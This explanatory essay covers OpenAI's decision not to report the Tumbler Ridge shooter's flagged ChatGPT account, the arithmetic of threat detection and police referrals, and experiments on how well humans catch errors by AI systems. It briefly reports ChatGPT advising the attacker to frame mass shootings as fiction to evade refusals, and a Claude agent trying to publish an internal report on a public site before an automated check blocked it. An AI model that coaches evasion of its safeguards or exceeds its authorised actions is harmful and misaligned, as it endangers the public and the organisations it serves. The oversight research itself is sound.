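American companies must report the child abuse material they find, but OpenAI argues that no law obliged it to report a threat of violence. It therefore wrote its own test for when to call the police. In June 2025 its software flagged a user who had described shootings, and its staff read the conversations. The company banned the user but did not tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

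### From the flag to the shooting

The user lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and wrote about gun violence over several days. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that after the automated system detected the account, human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police.

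About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the case, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The company decided that the conversations did not meet its test for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

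On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. About 25 people were injured. When the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban. Its system for catching banned users who return had missed her.

Accounts differ on who decided against a referral. Fortune (2026) reports that the dozen employees made the decision themselves, while The Decoder attributes it to management. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) covers allegations by survivors who are suing OpenAI. They allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon,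 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations was involved and says the investigators report to him. No court has tested these claims.

The conversations would help settle the matter, but outsiders can't yet read everything the reviewers saw. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused on 3 December to keep all of them secret, and that the parties are still negotiating over the complete logs.

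### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the current process. Software first scans conversations with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and fingerprints of known files. A trained reviewer then assesses each flagged conversation in light of the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or escalate the case for a more detailed review. If the violation carries a ban, OpenAI closes the account, and the user can appeal.

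Most cases end there. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental-health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

That wording is close to the test of June 2025, but OpenAI now applies it more flexibly. A user no longer has to state the target, means and timing of an attack. Someone who writes every night about shooting classmates, without naming a school or a date, could now qualify. A novelist or an angry teenager with no plans could also qualify, so the people who apply the looser test have to use more judgement.

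### Two hundred referrals and no denominator

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is a little over two a day worldwide, for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. It did not say how many accounts its software had flagged, how many referrals were mistaken, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

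Without the number of flags, outsiders cannot tell how selective the reviewers are, and without the outcomes nobody can calculate the precision of referrals. The figure of 200 could include 150 real threats or ten. OpenAI already publishes some counts of this kind. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026. The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to any particular measurements.

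Outcomes will be hard to count even if OpenAI tries. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the person may never have been dangerous. A missed threat usually comes to light only if an attack happens and somebody connects it to an account. The best available evidence would probably be what officers found, such as a weapon or a written plan, and a random audit of flags that reviewers dismissed.

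Anthropic has disclosed even less. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two referrals that became known through police records. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user of Anthropic's chatbot Claude claimed to have bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The user later said he had been joking, and by early September he faced no charges.

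About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and then said she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a review team read them, and the company reported her to the police. She told investigators she used Claude as a diary. She now faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026).

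More than three and a half days passed between the threat and the call in the San Francisco case, though Anthropic said the case showed its process "working as intended". A man who meant what he wrote could have acted in that time. Brinsa doesn't object to either referral, but he criticizes Anthropic's policies for describing what it may do without giving the threshold, the time limit, or what happens to conversations that don't meet the threshold.

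### Why most flags are wrong

Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, and this limits what any detector can do. In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to people who will attack someone unless stopped. The detector flags 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, like the hypothetical image classifier described earlier.

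The detector finds 900 real threats and raises 99,999 false alarms, which makes about 100,900 flags. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real threats that the detector flags, and *f* the share of harmless accounts that it flags, then

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

which here is 900/100,899, or 0.9%, even though the detector is right about 99.9% of harmless accounts.

Catching every real threat would raise precision only to 1%. To make half the flags correct, the company would have to cut false alarms from one in 1,000 harmless accounts to fewer than one in 100,000. Nobody knows the true base rate. One threat-assessment specialist told Mother Jones (2026) that more people may be vulnerable to chatbots' influence than the profession had expected. If there were 10,000 real threats instead of 1,000, precision would be about 8%.

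At ten minutes per flag, the reviewers need about 16,800 hours. That would take about ten full-time people if the flags arrive over a year, or more than a hundred if they arrive in a month. A large company can afford either. But the task is hard even with enough staff, because reviewers have to recognise one real threat among every 112 conversations, all of which looked alarming enough for the software to flag.

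The reviewers' rule then determines which users they refer to the police. Under a strict rule, they might refer 30% of the real threats they see and 0.1% of the harmless users. Under a looser rule, they might refer 80% of the real threats and 2% of the harmless users.

| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats referred | 270 | 720 |
| Harmless users referred | 100 | 2,000 |
| Precision of a referral | 73% | 26% |
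| Real threats not referred, including 100 that the software missed | 730 | 280 |

Under the looser rule, the company refers 450 more real threats and 1,900 more harmless people to the police, or about four harmless people for each extra threat. If the police prevent one in ten of the extra attacks they hear about, the looser rule adds 42 unnecessary referrals for each attack prevented. Many people would accept 42 short conversations with police to save a life, but fewer would accept 42 arrests. The right threshold therefore depends partly on what the police do with a referral, which the company doesn't control.

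### Should companies call the police sooner?

The government of British Columbia is suing OpenAI and claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The survivors are asking for damages and mandatory reporting of foreseeable violence, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that voluntary reporting leaves safety to people who make money from the product.

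One call to the police might not have prevented the attack. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026) reports that the police had already dealt with the attacker and removed guns from her home, so they may have known she might be dangerous. But that history also makes a referral more valuable, because the police could have read her conversations alongside their own file, which OpenAI presumably could not see. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, made a similar argument in CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*, when he asked which conversations the police are "currently blind to". A company that waits until its own evidence is conclusive will withhold cases that would look urgent beside a police record. Most users have no such record, so an average referral would add less than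 this one.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Verge in February that the company wanted to avoid the harm that overly broad referrals can do. Rijo describes a case in Brazil in which police arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI reported conversations about killing his son and attacking officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life. But if the lawyer is right about the missing replies, the police had less context than OpenAI's reviewers, and sending the whole exchange would be an easy improvement.

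Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, objects to making companies liable for failing to report private conversations, because this would weaken privacy and encourage more corporate surveillance. His objection applies less to OpenAI voluntarily lowering its threshold for reporting. OpenAI already scans conversations and has people read the flagged ones, so a lower threshold changes who learns of a threat more than how many conversations the company reads. A legal duty with penalties for missed threats would give companies reason to scan more closely and to report whatever they are unsure about. Platforms already have this incentive with child-safety reports. Emily Laidlaw, another law professor, told CFJC Today that any duty should be narrowly drafted to protect users' privacy while still covering serious threats.

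A lower threshold could also deter people who want help with violent thoughts. If they expect a visit from the police, they may stop confiding in a chatbot that could direct them to a doctor or a helpline. Some users treat these conversations as private writing, and the Florida woman said she was keeping a diary. A later section examines the evidence that surveillance discourages lawful behaviour.

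The Tumbler Ridge case only weakly supports this concern. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT recommended professional help to the attacker more than 500 times. Keeping her in conversation still did not protect anyone. OpenAI also said that she disliked the stricter replies it introduced in autumn 2025, wrote that she would use another AI model, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. Users who find one service too restrictive can move to another that may not monitor them at all. Companies therefore have reason to share a common standard, but this risk hardly justifies leaving a known threat unreported.

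In the same motion, on 7 December, OpenAI argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". Its own referral policy now goes further than that duty, because it covers users who have not named a target. It would therefore be hard for OpenAI to argue that a looser test is unworkable, but it can consistently object to being sued whenever it misjudges a case.

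Some of the disagreement comes from treating a call to the police as the only alternative to a ban. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's receive an alert if OpenAI closes the teenager's account over violence. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on hurting someone. A mistaken alert to a parent usually does less harm than a mistaken report to the police, so the threshold for alerting a parent can be lower. Alerting a parent would not suit every case, since the attacker in Tumbler Ridge killed her own mother.

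### Detection, judgement or the rule

In June 2025 the software flagged one account among hundreds of millions, but it failed when the same person came back with a second account. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times, but has not said how many of these refusals involved the second account. If even a few hundred did, simply counting refusals per user could have brought her to a reviewer again. She was also learning to disguise her intentions. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT itself advised her to present mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical.

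A failure of judgement would mean that the conversations met the test but the reviewers did not recognise it. A shortage of time seems unlikely to be the cause, because a dozen employees debated this one case. Kwon says that OpenAI's systems "leave the toughest calls to human judgment", which is "not infallible". If the survivors' account is correct, the investigators judged the case well and someone more senior overruled them. Training or hiring more reviewers would then help little. The remedy would be to let investigators contact the police themselves, or at least to require a written reason from anyone who overrules them.

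OpenAI's own explanation suggests that the problem was its referral rule. O'Leary wrote that the reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning in June 2025, but that the company would refer the same account under its current criteria. If so, careful reviewers could have applied the old rule correctly and still reached the wrong result. In the escalation formula, *r*, the chance that a reviewer corrects an error, is close to zero for any case the rule excludes, however skilled the reviewer.

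O'Leary's assurance is weaker evidence than it appears, because everyone at OpenAI knew by then what the user had done. A fair test would remove the names from the June 2025 conversations, mix them with a few hundred similar ones from people who never hurt anyone, and give them all to reviewers who do not recognise the June 2025 ones. The share of each group that the reviewers referred would show whether the new rule catches such a case and how many harmless users it also catches.

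O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter, which means before the attack. When a company loosens its criteria, it can recheck accounts it banned for violence under the old ones. O'Leary mentions no such re-examination. Those accounts would be a small fraction of all flags, and reviewers had already read them once. If the looser criteria were in place before February, a second review of the banned accounts could have led OpenAI to report this one to the police before the attack.

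## Experiments on reviewers who are shown a wrong or dangerous output

Nobody knows how often OpenAI's reviewers miss a real threat, because for most of the conversations they dismiss, nobody ever finds out whether the threat was real. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors themselves. The share that reviewers catch directly measures *r*, the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong verdict. In a 2026 experiment with more than a thousand people, *r* was 0.136, compared with the values of first 1 and then 0.6 used in the newspaper example.

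### One dangerous command

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. It used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced this default with an automated check for most subscribers. The check lets safe commands run and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the main evidence for the change.

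A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands.

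| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Human reviewers would have added little as a second line of defence behind the software. Testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, or 5%, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Because six is a small number, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, but even 11% is low.

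Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner and may have been careless from the start, which could explain part of the difference.

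Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result favours a change that lets its agent work for hours without interruption. The company does not report how often the testers or the check raised false alarms in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier test makes it unlikely that the check scored well by blocking too much. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless commands in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. It also let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, compared with 11% in the August experiment. In the real sessions, the agent had gone further than its user intended, which is harder to recognise than an obviously dangerous command.

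The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose customer database is at stake may read more carefully than someone paid to take part in a study, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful. Anthropic also reports evidence from real work. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which to use, and those who approve commands by hand may work on riskier systems. The figures therefore support the direction of the experiment's result but are weak evidence of its size.

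### Habit and rarity

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, which psychologists call *habituation*. Permission requests seem especially likely to produce it. Claude Code users approve 97% of them. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of requests were harmless. The drop from 17% to 5% is better evidence, and so are the steps people take to avoid the requests. By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

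About 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early in the session, which habit formed during the session can't explain. Some may already have had the habit, and some may not have understood what the command did. Another likely reason is that dangerous commands are rare.

People searching for something rare often miss it when it is there, which researchers call the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The targets were no harder to see, but a person who has found nothing in the last hundred images learns that "nothing there" is nearly always right, and so gives up sooner and needs more evidence before reporting a target.

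Many later experiments have repeated the finding. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became far more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable difference from untrained people. The true effect is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers could not obtain usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

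The effect also occurs in hospitals. In North American breast screening, three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of a breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed nearly as rare as before. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. They missed a much higher share of the cancers in their ordinary work than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the study for a miss rate of up to 30%.

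Rarity and habit are hard to separate in practice, because both come from long runs of harmless cases. Attention may be a link between them. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for common or rare targets. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

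Escalation makes errors more common in the reviewers' queue. In the newspaper example, the judge misjudges 2.6% of all comments but about 20% of the doubtful jokes. A moderator who reads only escalated comments therefore sees errors much more often than one who reads everything, and should be more alert to them. But the most harmful errors are also the rarest in the queue, since only 5% of the possible home addresses are real ones that the judge would let through.

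### Doctors with an AI that gets worse

The testers in Anthropic's study had to approve or refuse a command. Reviewing an automated judge's decision is harder in one respect, because the judge has already proposed an answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. To measure it, researchers need to know how well people do without that output.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper describes them all as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but set its advice to be right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten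 and none of the last ten. In the last set, they also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The others had to give their own answer first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer. The researchers expected the second procedure to protect people from bad advice.

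Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last, where random guessing would have averaged 50%. Every verdict in the last set was wrong, so accuracy there equals the share of wrong verdicts that participants rejected, and *r* is 0.58.

The recordings did not cause this fall. The group that answered first heard the same recordings and saw the same mismatched pictures, but their accuracy before seeing the AI's verdict did not fall significantly from one set to the next. After seeing the verdict, they changed right answers to wrong ones. In the last set, this group ended with 52% accuracy, compared with 65% for the group that saw the verdict first. The experiment gives no sign that answering first helps, but it doesn't show that it does harm either, because with 24 people in each group the difference could be due to chance.

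Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline unprompted afterwards, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who disagreed with a system they believed to be 96% accurate concluded that their own performance was getting worse.

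On the first set, the AI alone would have scored 90%, but participants scored 81% with its help. They must have rejected almost 10% of its right verdicts if they never caught its one error, and about 21% if they always caught it. This rejection rate is *w* in the escalation formula, and it was 3% in the newspaper example.

In the first set, the AI alone did better than the human and AI together, and in the other three, people alone did better. The Swedish breast-screening trial shows that doctors with an AI can do better than doctors alone, but that AI worked well throughout. A hospital can't assume that doctors who use an AI every day will notice if it starts to fail. It could compare a sample of the AI's judgements with confirmed diagnoses each month. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% would show up in a few dozen cases.

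In the experiment, a decline that might take months in a hospital happened over 40 recordings. The recordings always came in the same order, and the participants had no patient to examine. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice, but a doctor who could examine the patient would have more evidence to check the AI against.

### The same mark from a colleague or a machine

People who defer to a machine may simply be deferring to any earlier opinion. Researchers can test this by keeping the opinion the same and changing only its supposed source. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside the student's work showed which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, while others saw work with only one, which deserved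 a 2, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or to an AI.

| | Fair mark | Average distance from it, "colleague" | Average distance from it, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark of 5 | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient mark of 5 | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When a mark was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI had given it left more of the error uncorrected. Goulas and colleagues report a difference of 22% after adjusting for the teachers' age, training and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 14%. The AI label made no significant difference for lenient marks. The range of plausible effects for lenient marks includes one as large as that for harsh marks, but the label had a larger effect on harsh marks in an analysis of both groups together.

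Even with a colleague's name on the mark and the right answers listed beside it, teachers ended up between 1.4 and 1.9 points away from the fair mark, a gap much larger than the effect of the label. If every teacher had left the 5 alone, the average distance would have been 3. Some may have had their own reasons, such as giving credit for effort. But much of the pull towards the 5 seems to have come from the presence of an earlier mark, so replacing the AI with a human first reader would remove only a small part of it.

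The reason the AI label mattered is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers believing the AI was competent, and say that the label made a harsh grader seem more able. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both cases. The teachers gave these ratings after deciding on a mark, and a teacher who has just accepted a mark has a reason to rate its source highly.

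Unlike the heartbeat listeners, who relied too much on a bad system, some reviewers trust a good one too little. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists examined ultrasound scans of the heart, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. They misdiagnosed about a fifth of the severe cases. An AI had given every one of those cases a high probability of being severe, but the cardiologists corrected only a few of their mistakes when they saw its output.

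Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found both tendencies in one online fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated the precision of their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The loss of effort is the bigger problem for escalation, because it lowers *r* on confident errors, which are already hard to find because of the judge's confidence. If the newspaper shows its moderators "95% confident" beside a possible home address, it encourages them to read quickly when they need to take the most care. It could leave the number out, since the moderators need only the comment.

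### Changing the work

Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval before starting a task. This seems to support asking people for fewer, larger decisions. A plan takes a minute to read and arrives once, so users are less likely to approve it by reflex.

But plans differ from commands in more than frequency. A plan is written in ordinary language and offers the user a choice about how the work should go, so many users presumably reject plans because they want something different, rather than because they see a danger. Nobody has planted a dangerous step in a plan and counted how many people stopped it. Plans also can't cover what an agent does when something goes wrong. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated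 check blocked this, but a user who had approved the plan that morning would have had no chance to stop it.

Asking people to make fewer decisions is still useful, because if software handles the routine commands, they can spend their attention on the few with the highest stakes. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own experiment gives little reason to trust people to do this well when the changes arrive among hundreds of other requests, but it doesn't show how well they would do with only three a week.

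The evidence for planted test cases is stronger. Many countries require airports to insert images of guns and explosives into the X-rays of real bags, mainly to train screeners and check their performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such cases also help people find real targets. Students searched screens of letters for a T or an O that was usually absent. The researchers added 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary screens and revealed each planted target after the student had answered. With these additions, the share of real targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, and false alarms did not increase.

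An eye tracker showed that the 32 students in that test looked sooner at letters resembling the target they had met most often in the planted cases, so they were less likely to overlook it entirely. They did not examine more letters. In another experiment, where all the planted targets were of one kind, students became no better at finding the other kind. A moderation team that plants only street addresses should therefore expect no improvement in finding phone numbers, or in finding addresses or phone numbers disguised in a new way.

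The planted cases seem to help because they make targets seem common. Feedback alone can make targets seem rare. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in experiments where people were told after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A manager who congratulates moderators on each correct "no problem" may therefore be teaching them to miss problems. Some researchers have reduced the effect by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. An employer who did this would be deceiving staff, and in one mammography experiment such exaggerated feedback made people too ready to see cancer.

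Becker and colleagues list several other experiments that did not remove the effect. In these, people received live warnings about parts of an image they had not looked at, had to wait before answering, or saw half of the items at a time. Having two people search gave mixed results.

Hiding the AI's verdict until the reviewer has answered did not help in the heartbeat study either, but participants there could change their answer after seeing the verdict. An organisation could instead make the first answer final. If the reviewer and the AI disagree, a second reviewer who has seen neither answer can decide. This would have preserved the right answers that the listeners gave up. It takes as much reviewer time as working without an AI, and more when the two disagree, so it suits a small number of high-stakes cases.

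### Choosing and rotating reviewers

Reviewers also differ greatly in skill. David Dobolyi, Ahmed Abbasi and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test. They also compared how similar these people and six facial-recognition programs judged pairs of faces to be. The people who were best at recognising faces agreed with the programs at least 15% more often than others did, according to the Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*. Police forces often have a person check the matches a program proposes, but an average person may do this no better than a particular program, Dobolyi said in CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026).

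The study measured people's agreement with the programs, not how many of the programs' errors they caught. Skilled people may agree with a good program because both are usually right, but they may also share some of its mistakes. A skilled reviewer would then approve false matches that review is meant to catch. To test for shared mistakes, researchers would have to show people pairs that the program had wrongly matched.

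Ordinary reviewers could be much more accurate. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* cites a study in which people made errors on more than half of their attempts to match unfamiliar adult faces. Some police forces look for "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at this. But *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* notes that researchers have not agreed on what makes someone a super-recogniser or how to identify one. An employer would do better to test applicants on the kind of case they will review, using examples whose right answers are already known.

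Other signs that someone will be a good reviewer are unreliable. In the heartbeat study, professional experience made no difference to the results. In the Greek experiment, the AI label clearly affected teachers who were younger, more highly educated or more confident with technology, and had little or no effect on the others, though some of these comparisons are too imprecise to rely on. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) similarly concludes that people's attitudes to AI affect how they check its suggestions, even on tasks with a clear right answer. Enthusiasm for AI is therefore a poor reason to choose someone to review it.

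The evidence on mind wandering suggests that rotating people between tasks or giving them more breaks could slow the decline in their performance, but none of these experiments tested either measure. Anthropic's figures suggest the benefit would be limited, because the testers did badly from the start. If rotation kept every reviewer as alert as the testers were early in their sessions, *r* would be about 0.17, and five in six dangerous commands would still go through.

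### A review with *r* = 0.136

If reviewers never overturn a right verdict, a case is worth reviewing under the escalation formula when its chance of error exceeds the cost of a review divided by *r* times the loss from an error:

1 − *p* > *c*/(*rL*).

At *r* = 0.136, the chance of error needed to justify a review is about 7.4 times (1/0.136) what it is with a perfect reviewer. For the newspaper's ordinary comments, where a review costs 1 and an error costs 10, this threshold rises from 10% to 74%. A calibrated judge choosing between two verdicts is never more than 50% likely to be wrong, so no ordinary comment is worth reviewing. For comments that may contain a home address, where an error costs 500, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 1.5%. These comments have a 5% chance of error, so they are still worth reviewing.

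The next table shows the loss that one review prevents. A review that prevents a loss of less than 1 costs more than it saves.

| *r* | Where the figure comes from | Possible address | Doubtful joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect reviewer | 25 | 2 |
| 0.6 | Assumed in the newspaper example | 15 | 1.2 |
| 0.17 | Testers early in a session | 4.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.136 | All testers | 3.4 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | Testers after 50 or more requests | 1.25 | 0.1 |

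With perfect moderators, the best selection of 400 reviews prevented a loss of 5,400 a day. At *r* = 0.136, the same selection prevents a loss of 734 and costs 400. The newspaper would do better to review the 200 possible addresses and none of the jokes, because this would prevent a loss of 680 at a cost of 200.

The moderators would then have half of their time free. With reviewers this weak, improving reviews is a better investment than adding more. Each percentage point added to *r* on the possible addresses is worth 50 a day. Spending twice as long on each address would cost an extra 200, so it would be worthwhile if it raised *r* by more than four points. Planting one test case for every three real ones, as in the letter experiment, would cost about 67 a day and be worthwhile if *r* rose by 1.4 points. The students in that experiment gained 7.6 points, though they were looking for letters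 and started from a much higher rate.

Wrongly overturned verdicts reduce the value further, by about 0.3 per review of a possible address at the rate used earlier. This hardly matters at *r* = 0.136, but at *r* = 0.05 it turns a small gain into a small loss. The newspaper should then stop reviewing even the possible addresses until its moderators have rested.

A figure from coding commands may not apply to comments, and a home address is probably easier to recognise than a destructive command. The newspaper can measure its own *r* by planting comments with known answers. If a team catches 30 of 50 planted addresses, its true rate is probably between about 46% and 74%, and planting 200 would halve that margin. The planted comments should be spread out, as the old mammograms were in the hospital study. Frequent ones would make the moderators more alert, and the newspaper would overestimate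 how many real addresses they normally catch.

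## What people do when they know they are watched

*Reactivity* is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is observed. It affects both the people who write comments and the people who review them. For example, moderators who work out which comments their employer has planted to test them may take care only with those. Reactivity can spoil a measurement, because people may behave better during a test than at other times. It can also be the purpose of watching, as with a visible camera above a shop's till.

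### The factory lights

Reactivity is often called the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago where engineers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927. In the usual account, the women who assembled relays and wound coils worked faster after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights. Levitt and List (2009) analysed the original records in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* and called the supposed patterns "entirely fictional".

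The engineers altered the lights on Sundays, so each new level began on a Monday. Output rose from Saturday to Monday by as much in weeks when the lighting stayed the same as in weeks when it changed. The season explains the longer rises and falls in output better than attention does. In the first year, output in all three rooms climbed to about 10% above its starting level and fell back after the experiments stopped for the summer. The next year, the engineers experimented in only one room, but output rose in all three and fell in all three the following summer.

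A smaller effect may remain. Levitt and List found that output was 3 to 4% higher during experiments, after allowing for the weather, the light and the general upward trend. The difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month. This stricter comparison rules out a sudden jump when an experiment began or ended, but it could miss a change that built up over many months. Output also responded a little more to artificial light than to daylight, and the women knew the engineers controlled the artificial light. But a typical change in artificial light altered output by less than 1%.

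Later experiments at the factory varied rest breaks and working hours, and writers often cite them as further proof that being watched changes how people work. Levitt and List also found daily records for the early part of those experiments, and these gave little support for that claim either.

### Clean hands while the auditor is looking

Hospitals offer better evidence, because sensors can count how often staff clean their hands whether or not anyone is watching. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley and colleagues (2014) recorded every use of soap and hand rub in two units for eight months and tracked the auditors who walked around checking on staff.

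Staff used dispensers 3.75 times an hour when an auditor could see them. At the same time, they used dispensers out of the auditors' sight 1.48 times an hour, and the week before, they had used the visible ones 1.07 times an hour. The rate was only 1.50 in the few minutes before an auditor arrived, so the auditors had not simply come at busy times. Use increased in the corridors but did not change significantly inside patients' rooms.

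Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, compared a student's open observations in a German intensive care unit with counts from the dispensers. While the student watched, staff cleaned their hands on 70% of the occasions that the World Health Organization's guidelines require. Rahe and colleagues estimated the everyday figure at about 53%. However, they report that dispenser use averaged 3.9 per patient per hour with the student there and 2.6 on other days, a third lower, which implies an everyday figure of about 47%. Use returned to its usual level as soon as the student stopped watching. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80 to 85% in the same unit over the years, so staff may react more strongly to an observer with authority.

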